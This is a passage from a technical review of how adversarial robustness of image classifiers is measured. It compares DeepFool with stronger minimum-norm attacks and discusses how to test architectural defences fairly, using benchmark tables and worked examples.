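A score of 0.01 means that the perturbation needed is, on average, 1% as long as the image. Dividing by ‖x‖₂ adjusts for differences in image size between data sets, but it also makes the score depend on how pixel values are represented. For example, subtracting the average image from every input, a common preparatory step, changes ‖x‖₂ even if each image stays the same distance from the boundary.

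Images that the network already gets wrong also affect the score. DeepFool measures how far an image must move to lose the label the network gave it, whether or not that label is correct. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that an already misclassified image needs no perturbation, and that pushing it over the nearest boundary may correct the mistake. This matters little on MNIST, where the error rates were below 2%, but GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3% of the ImageNet images, and the score is an average over all of them.

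The table gives the original scores, with the time each method took per image. LeNet, Network in Network (NIN), CaffeNet and GoogLeNet are convolutional networks. The older method, from Szegedy and colleagues, minimises the loss for a chosen wrong label plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation, and repeats this with different weights on the penalty.

| Network and data | DeepFool | Older method | FGSM |
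|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (10 ms) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (50 ms) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | – | 0.035 (50 ms) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | – | 0.047 (80 ms) |

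DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, and it found slightly smaller perturbations than the older method in a small fraction of the time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the ImageNet runs on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop. DeepFool's perturbations may be smaller partly because the older method has to keep every pixel within its valid range. DeepFool's formulas have no such constraint, although the CleverHans implementation clips the pixels.

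FGSM was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it used a single ε for each data set and because it changes every pixel by the same amount, which makes its perturbations larger than necessary in the ℓ2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ norm, for which FGSM was designed. FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's in that norm, compared with about three and a half to five times as large in the ℓ2 norm.

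Among the ImageNet networks, CaffeNet is also more robust than GoogLeNet by DeepFool's scores but less robust by FGSM's. DeepFool's perturbations were much smaller, and so closer to the true minimum. An evaluator who had only FGSM would probably have picked the wrong architecture.

### When a weak attack judges a defence

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to check an early form of adversarial training. They fine-tuned the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the training set. They trained one copy of each network only on images perturbed by DeepFool and another only on images perturbed by FGSM.

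Fine-tuning on DeepFool's images raised the robustness score by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for NIN, while fine-tuning on FGSM's images lowered it in some cases. NIN's error on ordinary test images rose from 11.5% to 21.2% after fine-tuning on FGSM's images and fell slightly, to 11.2%, with DeepFool's.

The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To test this, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before fine-tuning, and the resulting networks were less robust. On MNIST, a magnified perturbation can turn a 1 into something a person would also read as a 7, so the network was learning from wrongly labelled images.

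They then compared how well the two attacks measure robustness. They fine-tuned NIN on FGSM's images again, with a 90% lower learning rate, and measured the network's robustness with both attacks after each pass. DeepFool showed that the network became less robust after the first pass. FGSM's measurements did not show this loss and overstated the benefit of the fine-tuning.

This was an early demonstration that testing a defence with a weak attack can give misleading results, though it involved only one network. The attack's accuracy may be only part of the explanation, because the network had been training on FGSM's own perturbations and may have become harder for FGSM in particular to fool. The same doubt applies to the gains of 40% and 50%, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured with DeepFool on networks that had trained on DeepFool's images. A different minimum-norm attack would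 have been a better check.

### Why it suited comparisons of architectures

DeepFool's most obvious attraction was its speed. At the rates in the table, measuring NIN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take DeepFool about three hours on the laptop, while the older method would need more than five and a half days. A researcher trying out several activation functions would have time for DeepFool but probably not for the older method.

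DeepFool also needs no budget ε, which helps because the ranking of two networks can depend on the ε that the evaluator picks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranks 20 CIFAR-10 models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at various ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the models move by at least five places as the budget changes. The paper recommends using minimum-norm attacks to plot the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, although DeepFool is not among the seven attacks it uses.

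DeepFool gives one distance for each image, and averaging these distances loses information. Suppose every image lies 1 from the boundary in network A, while in network B half the images lie at 0.2 and half at 2. Network B has the higher mean, 1.1 against 1. But an attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.5 can fool B on half the images and A on none, while an attacker limited to 1.5 can fool A on every image and B on only half. A comparison of two architectures should therefore report the distribution of distances as well as the average robustness score.

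Researchers soon used DeepFool purely to measure distances. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance to the boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images as networks learned to classify MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. When DeepFool found no small adversarial perturbation for an image, they added random noise and tried again, so that every image had a distance.

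The average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the error on test images was still falling. Adversarial training of the same architectures largely prevented the decline. Misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, so a network's accuracy can also affect its average distance.

Researchers still use DeepFool to compare defences. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare a filter modelled on the retina with other defences, but they also found signs that the filter masks gradients.

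## How close does DeepFool come to the true distance?

DeepFool can overestimate the distance to a decision boundary even when the network's gradients are accurate, because it is a greedy algorithm that stops as soon as the label changes, without searching for a smaller perturbation. Croce and Hein note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that finding the smallest perturbation exactly is NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, and that exact solvers need too much computation to run on large, normally trained networks.

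### A boundary that bends

Take a classifier with two inputs that decides by the sign of

f(x) = x₂ − x₁²

Its boundary is a parabola, and the input (0, 2) lies inside it. The gradient is (−2x₁, 1), which is (0, 1) at this input. The score is 2, so DeepFool moves straight down by 2 and lands on the boundary at (0, 0). Ignoring the 2% overshoot, it reports a distance of 2.

The sides of the bowl are closer. The squared distance from (0, 2) to a point (x₁, x₁²) on the parabola is

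x₁² + (x₁² − 2)²

This is smallest when x₁² = 1.5, where it equals 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The true distance is √1.75, or about 1.32, so DeepFool's answer is 51% too long.

The shortest path to a smooth boundary always meets it at a right angle, but checking for a right angle would not reveal DeepFool's error here. The perturbation is vertical and the parabola is horizontal at (0, 0), although every nearby point on the boundary is closer to the input. Paiton and colleagues state a further condition, which DeepFool's answer fails. Where the boundary curves round the input, its radius of curvature at the nearest point must exceed the distance to that point, but at (0, 0) the radius is 0.5 and the distance is 2.

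This matters for any defence that changes curvature. Suppose a network has a flat boundary 1.32 below the input, which DeepFool would measure exactly. An architectural change then bends the boundary into the parabola. The true distance is still 1.32, but DeepFool's estimate rises to 2, so the evaluator records a false 51% gain in robustness.

The error depends on how far the input is from the boundary compared with how sharply the boundary bends. For the same parabola, DeepFool's distance from (0, 0.5) is exact. From (0, 1) it is 15% too long, and from (0, 10) it is 10 when the true distance is 3.1.

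### What theory can guarantee

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary of a two-class classifier. The proof assumes that some boundary point is close enough to the input, and that the gradient does not become too small or change too quickly around the input. It does not show that DeepFool finds the nearest boundary point.

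*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any angle, however small, there is a band around the boundary in which the gradient is within that angle of the line to the nearest boundary point. DeepFool's first step therefore points in nearly the right direction for inputs that are close enough to the boundary, as in the parabola example. But the result requires a gradient that varies continuously, and the gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear pieces. As Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues restate it, the result also doesn't give the width of the band.

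*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) bounds the error of a distance estimate, but uses a different method from DeepFool. It assumes a known limit on how quickly the network's output can change, and searches a grid of inputs instead of following gradients. If the grid is fine enough, the smallest distance found on it is never below the true distance and exceeds it by at most half the size of a grid cell. But even with only two values per pixel, a grid for MNIST digits has 2⁷⁸⁴ points, which is too many to search completely. For a large network, researchers normally cannot bound the error of a DeepFool estimate in this way.

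### How large the error is in practice

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to check whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. Most perturbations still fooled the network until they were shortened by about a tenth, so DeepFool had usually gone well past the boundary.

DeepFool did worse on direction than on distance. The cosine between a perturbation and the gradient at the perturbation's endpoint should be 1. It averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a larger WideResNet.

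A line search easily corrects overshooting by moving the final point back along the perturbation until it reaches the boundary. On one ordinary and three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%. But it can't correct the perturbation's direction. On the ordinary network, it reduced DeepFool's perturbation size from 0.19 to 0.16, while the researchers' improved attack, SuperDeepFool, reached 0.09.

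### Attacks that come closer

Later minimum-norm attacks keep searching after they have found an adversarial example, or correct its direction, or both.

The Carlini-Wagner attack refines Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method. It looks for the perturbation r that minimises

‖r‖² + c · max(0, lead of the original class at x + r)

where the lead is the gap between the original class's logit and the highest of the others. Minimising both terms together lets the attack slide along the boundary towards a closer point, which DeepFool cannot do. Like the older method, it repeats the whole optimisation for many values of the constant c.

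Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) removes this constant. At each step it follows the gradient, then rescales the perturbation to a target length. DDN lowers the target slightly if the current perturbation fools the network and raises it otherwise. The length then moves up and down around the boundary while the direction improves. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to other norms, including ℓ∞. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it also uses DeepFool's linear formula to estimate how long the perturbation should be.

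The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, resembles DeepFool more closely. It also projects onto the boundary of a linear approximation, but its projection accounts for the limits on valid pixel values. It pulls each step towards the original image, and after crossing the boundary it moves part of the way back and continues. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

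SuperDeepFool, whose inventors include DeepFool's first author, adds one operation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, takes the gradient w of the gap between the new and old classes at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

r ← (r · w) w / ‖w‖²

If the shortened perturbation no longer fools the network, the attack runs DeepFool again from there. A line search finishes the job.

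On the parabola, the true distance from (0.1, 2), just off the axis, is 1.23. DeepFool crosses the boundary in one step and gives a distance of 1.95, which a line search reduces to 1.83. SuperDeepFool's projection turns the perturbation towards the side of the parabola and shortens it to 1.64, and the line search then reduces it to 1.33, 8% more than the true distance. From (0, 2), however, SuperDeepFool does no better than DeepFool, because the perturbation already meets the boundary at a right angle and the projection leaves it unchanged.

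Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all these attacks on the same networks. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Attack | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
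| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

Every later attack beat DeepFool on every network. On the ordinary ResNet-50, DeepFool's median was about three times as long as FAB's and FMN's. The exact ratios may be unreliable, because the paper gives two DeepFool figures, 0.26 and 0.19, for an ordinary WideResNet of the same design. SuperDeepFool's narrow lead over FAB and FMN also calls for some caution because its own inventors reported it, although it is harder to dispute that the attack needs little computation.

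DeepFool's error does not cancel out when an evaluator compares two networks. After adversarial training, the ResNet-50's boundary was about 4.4 times as far away as before when measured with DeepFool, but about nine times as far when measured with SuperDeepFool, so DeepFool understated the benefit by about half. One possible reason is that adversarial training also flattens the boundary, as Paiton and colleagues measured, which would make DeepFool more accurate on the trained network.

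DeepFool's error can also make an architectural change look more effective than it is. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without pooling layers, including max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch. With max-pooling, DeepFool's median distance rose from 0.40 to 0.90, an apparent gain of 125%. SuperDeepFool's rose from 0.16 to 0.21, and the gain was between 21% and 56% under the five stronger attacks they tried. Pooling probably did help, since robust accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, but DeepFool greatly overstated the gain. The parabola doesn't obviously explain this case, because the network with pooling had lower curvature by the researchers' measure.

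*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), which measures distances to the boundary within chosen subspaces, uses DeepFool because it is efficient and other attacks generally found very similar perturbations. The same may well hold for some other networks, as the high cosine for LeNet suggests, but an evaluator has to check it for each new architecture.

The newer attacks also do poorly on some networks. On an MNIST network trained to be verifiably robust, the best attack found a median distance of 1.26. DeepFool's median was 5.31 and FAB's was 3.34, while Carlini-Wagner fooled the network on fewer than 5% of the images.

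### A test of the attacks themselves

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the networks, settings and computing budget for the comparison, and their attack usually wins. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to compare attacks fairly. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. They ran these on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection on four ImageNet networks. They report 815 experiments, though their subtotals for the two data sets add up to 650.

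Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the network's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Limiting steps instead would have been unfair because some attacks use several queries per step. AttackBench keeps the shortest successful perturbation found within the limit, even if the attack would have returned a longer one found later. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, it searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, so these attacks also produce a distance for each image.

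Nobody knows the true minimum distances, so Cinà and colleagues used the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and each attack has its own curve on or above it. An attack's optimality on a network is

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pooled attacks leave no image correctly classified. A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the pooled curve, up to ε₀. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the best perturbation in the pool and 0% if it finds nothing within ε₀.

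For the ten inputs from the first section, at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0, ρ is 1, ε₀ is 2 and A* is 1.1. The crude attack whose distances were all two thirds too long has an area of 1.5, so its optimality is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1.1), or 56%.

DeepFool did badly. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, its version in the Foolbox library scored 40.6% in the ℓ2 norm and its version in the ART library scored 32.3%. Both were among the five worst results the paper lists, as was FGSM's ℓ2 version at 37.9%. DDN and a version of PGD with automatic step sizes (APGD) scored highest, at 92.9%. In the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool scored 46.8%.

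The average hides large differences between networks. The table shows the ℓ2 scores for one implementation of each attack.

| Attack | No defence | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Adversarial training with extra data | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 57.6% | 27.1% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
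| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 96.4% | 81.2% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 83.2% |

The last column is a case of spoiled gradients, and it lowers DeepFool's average. Without it, the Foolbox version would average about 50%, still far below the others. The variation across the remaining columns is more worrying for anyone comparing architectures, because using an attack that scores 67% on one network and 27% on another can easily lead to the wrong ranking.

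The limit of 2,000 queries didn't constrain the Foolbox version of DeepFool, which stops once the label changes. It fooled the undefended network on every image, using about 160 queries per image and taking about a twelfth as long as DDN. The ART version made about five backward passes for every forward pass. It used all 2,000 queries on three of the networks and fooled the undefended network on only 78% of images.

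Other attacks' scores also depended heavily on whose code the researchers ran. On the undefended network, FMN scored 97.6% in its inventors' version and 66.2% in Foolbox's, no better than DeepFool. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, APGD fell from 90.9% to about 26% in ART, because ART's default of five random starts instead of one used up the queries. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including an indexing mistake that could crash the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool on a batch of images. On the AttackBench project page, they warn that such faults may have inflated published results.

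A high AttackBench score means only that few attacks in the pool did better, and all the attacks in the pool use gradients. AttackBench also didn't include SuperDeepFool, so its results neither confirm nor contradict that attack's claimed lead.

### What to use instead

In the 2025 version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues advise testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. Combining several attacks may also help, since no single attack scored 100% in their tests. Scionis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AttackBench, developed this approach in 2026. Their program builds a set of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one improves optimality most per extra query. For each image, it then keeps the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks finds.

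For the ℓ2 norm, the set of attacks that needs the fewest queries uses 4,000 per image. These are divided among a version of APGD adapted to look for minimum distances and two attacks, ALMA and PDGD, that automatically balance the length of the perturbation against misclassification. This set did at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve of robust accuracy on 12 of 13 networks that the researchers had not used to build the set. They chose the attacks from a pool that included DDN and FMN but not DeepFool.

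An evaluator who wants to know whether an architectural change moved the boundary should use a combination of this kind. If that takes too much computation, DDN, FMN and SuperDeepFool are reasonable choices for ℓ2 distances, preferably running at least two of them on every network and keeping the shortest perturbation for each image. It also helps to run the chosen library's version on an ordinary network with published results, to check for errors in the code.

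DeepFool is still useful for showing quickly that a defence doesn't work. Its distances are upper bounds on the true distance, so a short one is conclusive. The median of 0.31 for the ordinary ResNet-50 was more than three times too long, but it was still only about a tenth of the ℓ2 budget of 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. A researcher with many candidate architectures can use DeepFool to discard those that fail badly, then run a stronger attack on the rest, since a long DeepFool distance doesn't show that a defence works.

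A better search may not be enough when a defence spoils the gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, which all use gradients, do not evaluate such defences faithfully. Such a defence can make an otherwise strong attack fail almost completely. In AttackBench, FAB scored at least 86% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks and 1.2% on the fifth.

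## How is an architectural change tested, and what makes the comparison fair?

Researchers usually test an architectural change by training a network with and without it, in the same way and on the same data, and then attacking both versions. They report how large the perturbations had to be to cause errors, or how accurate each version remained when perturbations were limited to a fixed size. If the altered network does better, they credit the change. This conclusion is sound only if the attack is about equally good at finding whatever adversarial examples each network has, and nothing else that affects robustness differs between the networks. Many published comparisons don't meet one of these conditions.

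### One change under several attacks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Networks*, changed the basic operation of a convolutional network. An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by a patch x of the image, which gives

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Liu and colleagues replaced this with h(‖x‖) · g(θ), so that they could choose separately how the output depends on the patch's length and on its direction. In their SphereConv version, h is constant and only the angle matters. In BallConv, h grows with ‖x‖ up to a limit and then stays level, and TanhConv is a smooth version of BallConv. All three have bounded outputs, which Liu and colleagues expected to squeeze each class into a smaller region of the network's internal space and make the network harder to fool.

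Liu and colleagues trained nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. BIM took 20 steps, and both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The table gives the accuracy of the networks that had no adversarial training. For the transferred attack, they made the adversarial examples using an ordinary network.

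| Attack | Ordinary | SphereConv | BallConv | TanhConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35% | 88.58% | 91.13% | 91.45% |
| FGSM, white-box | 18.82% | 43.64% | 50.47% | 52.60% |
| BIM, white-box | 8.67% | 8.89% | 7.74% | 10.18% |
| BIM, transferred | 36.22% | 43.10% | 27.48% | 29.06% |

TanhConv nearly tripled the network's accuracy against FGSM, but almost all of that advantage disappeared against BIM, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness. BallConv and TanhConv also did worse than the ordinary network against the transferred examples.

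Liu and colleagues also ran DeepFool on 10,000 test samples and plotted the length of each perturbation. DeepFool needed much larger perturbations for the decoupled networks, and Liu and colleagues concluded that these networks are much harder to fool. The BIM results limit that conclusion, because about nine images in ten have an adversarial example within the budget on every network. The decoupled networks' boundaries may still be somewhat farther away within that budget, which a test at a single ε can't measure. But DeepFool overestimates distances to curved boundaries, and Liu and colleagues describe BallConv and TanhConv as strongly nonlinear. A stronger minimum-norm attack would be needed to determine whether the boundaries are farther away.

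### Replacing a part of a trained network

Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, avoided retraining altogether. They took trained networks and replaced each ReLU with a function that outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold κ, and then outputs the input unchanged:

J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise

The change is meant to suppress weak signals, including those that a small perturbation creates. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the two networks have identical weights and differ only in κ. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs fell by no more than about two percentage points.

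Erichson and colleagues measured the average perturbation, as a percentage of the image's length, with a 7-step DeepFool attack and a 1,000-step trust-region attack. They used the trust-region attack in place of Carlini-Wagner, which takes more compute.

| Network | DeepFool (ℓ2), ReLU → JumpReLU | Trust region, ReLU → JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet type, MNIST | 21.8% → 44.9% | 18.9% → 25.0% |
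| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% → 10.6% | 1.3% → 1.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% → 18.5% | 1.3% → 1.9% |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 7.5% → 43.8% | 4.8% → 6.1% |
| MobileNetV2, adversarially trained | 5.3% → 51.4% | 4.1% → 4.9% |

In the last row, JumpReLU appears to make the network almost ten times as robust when tested with DeepFool, but only 20% more robust when tested with the trust-region attack. In the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool's figure for the same network rose even more, from 4.7% to 62.6%. The shorter perturbations are the better measure of robustness because they did fool the network. Erichson and colleagues acknowledge that the trust-region attack is stronger, but emphasise the DeepFool figures in their summary of the results. The modest gains in the right-hand column may also be too high, because the trust-region attack also relies on gradients, which don't capture the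 jump at κ.

They also attacked the JumpReLU networks with examples made on the ReLU versions. For the ordinary WideResNet, accuracy was 40% on DeepFool's examples and 0.39% on PGD's. DeepFool stops just past the boundary of the network it attacks, so a slight shift in the boundary can put its examples back on the correct side. Transferred DeepFool examples are therefore a very weak test of a modified network.

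No one seems to have published an independent retest of JumpReLU. A retest would be worth doing because the code is public and the paper's own figures are so inconsistent.

Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023), in *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, capped the output of each ReLU unit. On a small MNIST network with a cap of 0.01, accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 rose from 9.47% to 89.61%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which had no limit on perturbation size, still fooled the capped network on about 92% of the images. The paper doesn't report how large those perturbations were, so they may have exceeded PGD's budget.

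Other results suggest that PGD was failing on the capped network. After adversarial training with PGD, the capped network kept 95.43% accuracy under PGD but only 89.21% under FGSM, although PGD's ten steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's one. Sooksatra and colleagues also treated a nearby point with zero gradient as evidence of robustness because a gradient-based attack would have to stop there, but stopping the attack doesn't move the decision boundary.

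### The same test for changes in training

Researchers also use before-and-after attacks to judge training methods that change a network's internal geometry but not its architecture. In the doctoral thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations*, Rosar Kos Lassance (2020) added a penalty to the training loss that grows when the total similarity between images of different classes changes sharply from one layer to the next. The penalty is meant to stop the network from stretching or squeezing the space between classes too abruptly.

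To save time, Rosar Kos Lassance ran DeepFool on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, and reports that the penalty increased the median distance by 50%. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, median accuracy rose from 1.18% to 5.2%, so despite the large relative gain in distance, the network classified only about four more images in a hundred correctly.

To check whether the penalty only made the gradients less useful to an attacker, he attacked the networks with FGSM examples made on other networks. Examples from a third network, trained with a different method, left the ordinary network with 60.74% accuracy and the penalised one with 74.96%. This attack didn't use the penalised network's gradients, so its higher accuracy is some evidence of a real improvement. But the transferred attack was weak. White-box PGD at about the same noise level reduced the penalised network's accuracy to 5.2%, so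 the check is little help in judging how large the improvement is.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (September 2025), Ren, Du and colleagues trained a network one layer at a time. Each layer's loss pushes the ratio of between-class distances to within-class distances towards a chosen value. They compared this network with one of the same architecture trained in the usual way, on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. They report that, as the perturbation grew, the network trained layer by layer was more accurate than the other, averaged over ten runs.

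The abstract of that paper claims robustness "against white or black box attacks", but the tests it describes are FGSM and Gaussian noise. Because the noise is random, only FGSM searches for a harmful direction, and it does so in a single step. The network's tanh units flatten out for large inputs, which can shrink the gradient that FGSM uses. These results support a claim about FGSM and random noise. An iterated attack such as PGD would be the obvious next test.

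### Finding the part responsible

A new architecture usually differs from the old one in several ways, so even a real gain can be hard to attribute to any one change. In *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) attacked 14 pretrained ImageNet models from three families with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The attacks' average success rate fell from 73.33% on Inception V3 to 48.57% on Inception V4 and 40.23% on Inception-ResNet V2. It also fell from 97.63% on MobileNet V2 to 91.10% on the large version of MobileNet V3.

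Juraev and colleagues attribute the MobileNet improvement to three features of the newer design, including a new activation function. But MobileNet V3 introduced these features together, and the researchers didn't test them separately. They also didn't retrain the models with a common procedure, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. They treat a longer attack time as a sign of robustness too, but Inception-ResNet V2 has twice as many parameters as Inception V3 and more than three times as many layers, so each gradient takes longer to compute whether or not the network is robust.

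The study's most controlled comparison concerns batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It used four VGG networks of different depths, each with and without batch normalisation. Attacks succeeded more often on the versions with batch normalisation, by 3.93 percentage points for FGSM, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for Carlini-Wagner. Each network was tested on 1,000 images, so the PGD difference is about 25 extra successes in 4,000 attempts, which retraining the same networks might produce by chance.

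In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) changed only the first layer of a ResNet-20. They enlarged its filters from 3×3 to 15×15 pixels, increased the number of filters from 16 to 256, and added 5×5 max-pooling. They trained all eight combinations of these changes on CIFAR-10, which let them separate the effect of each change.

| Change to the first layer | Accuracy under PGD | Clean accuracy |
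|---|---|---|
| None | 27.22% | 91.26% |
| More filters | 29.91% | 91.16% |
| Max-pooling | 45.37% | 88.35% |
| Larger filters | 45.54% | 85.68% |
| Larger filters, more of them | 40.12% | 86.64% |
| Max-pooling, more filters | 49.92% | 89.72% |
| Max-pooling, larger filters | 51.71% | 80.99% |
| All three | 59.93% | 83.09% |

The effect of adding filters depends on pooling. When the filters are large, adding more of them lowers robust accuracy by about five points without max-pooling but raises it by about eight with it. A study that tested each change only by itself would have missed this. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues had also found a benefit from max-pooling, measuring longer distances with it under several attacks.

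The AutoAttack test supports the main result. All three changes together raised accuracy from 12.41% to 55.14%. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so spoiled gradients alone are unlikely to explain so large a gain. But the perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Suresh and colleagues also report that their network beats one that another team adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network gave up clean accuracy to resist much larger perturbations than the test included, so the comparison doesn't show which network is more robust at 8/255.

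Juraev and colleagues tested models that other people had built. In every other case so far, the researchers who proposed the change also chose and ran the attacks.

### What has to stay the same

Training both networks with identical settings isn't always fair, because the settings may suit one of them better. Liu and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with the Adam optimiser. The ordinary network had an error of 26.69% and a TanhConv version 21.17%. When they switched to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the errors were 21.55% and 21.12%, so the gap shrank from 5.52 points to 0.43. They used Adam for all their robustness tests, so the ordinary network may have been at a disadvantage there too. It is fairer to tune both networks equally and report the best version of each. Ren and colleagues chose the best settings of their new loss for each layer, so a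 baseline needs a comparable search.

The networks being compared should also use the same training and test data, preprocessed in the same way. Ren and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 images and converted them to greyscale, so their results should not be compared with anyone else's.

Clean accuracy matters because it limits how accurate a network can be under attack. Before any attack, TanhConv was six points more accurate than the ordinary network, while the network with Suresh and colleagues' new first layer was eight points less accurate. Juraev and colleagues dealt with such differences by using only images that all 14 models classified correctly. That puts every model at 100% before the attack, but it removes the harder images, on which the models may differ most. Reporting clean and robust accuracy on the full test set avoids this selection.

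Perturbation sizes should be in the same norm and in the units of the original pixels. If a network's preprocessing divides each pixel value by 0.25, a perturbation of 0.03 after that step changes the image by only 0.0075. An evaluator who sets ε after preprocessing therefore gives this network a budget four times smaller than intended. The range of pixel values also matters. Ren and colleagues scaled theirs from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.1 in their tests corresponds to 0.05 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

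For a fair comparison, the attack must run long enough to succeed on each network, which may take more steps on one than on the other. Erichson and colleagues found that PGD needed more steps to fool the JumpReLU networks as often as the originals, but their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used seven steps for both versions. A longer attack could therefore remove part of the apparent gain. An evaluator can check this by adding steps until the accuracy of both networks stops falling.

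Two copies of a network trained from different random seeds will differ somewhat in robustness. Training each version several times shows how large this variation is, and a difference between versions that is smaller than the variation is weak evidence that the architectural change had an effect. Rosar Kos Lassance and Ren and colleagues used ten runs for most of their tests. Replacing part of an already trained network, as with JumpReLU, mostly avoids this problem because both versions come from the same run, although the effect might still differ on another run's weights.

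### Why one number is not enough

Even in a perfectly controlled comparison, a single image can make the mean distance to the boundary misleading. Suppose four test images lie at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 from the boundary in network A, and all four lie at 0.6 in network B. The mean is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, so A seems more robust. But an attacker who can move each image by up to 0.5 can fool A on three of the four images and B on none.

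| Budget ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

A's mean is high because of one very distant image. An architectural change can easily raise the mean this way if it makes an attack move a long way on a few inputs. The median, 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, gives the better ranking for small budgets, but it doesn't show that A does better once the budget exceeds 0.6.

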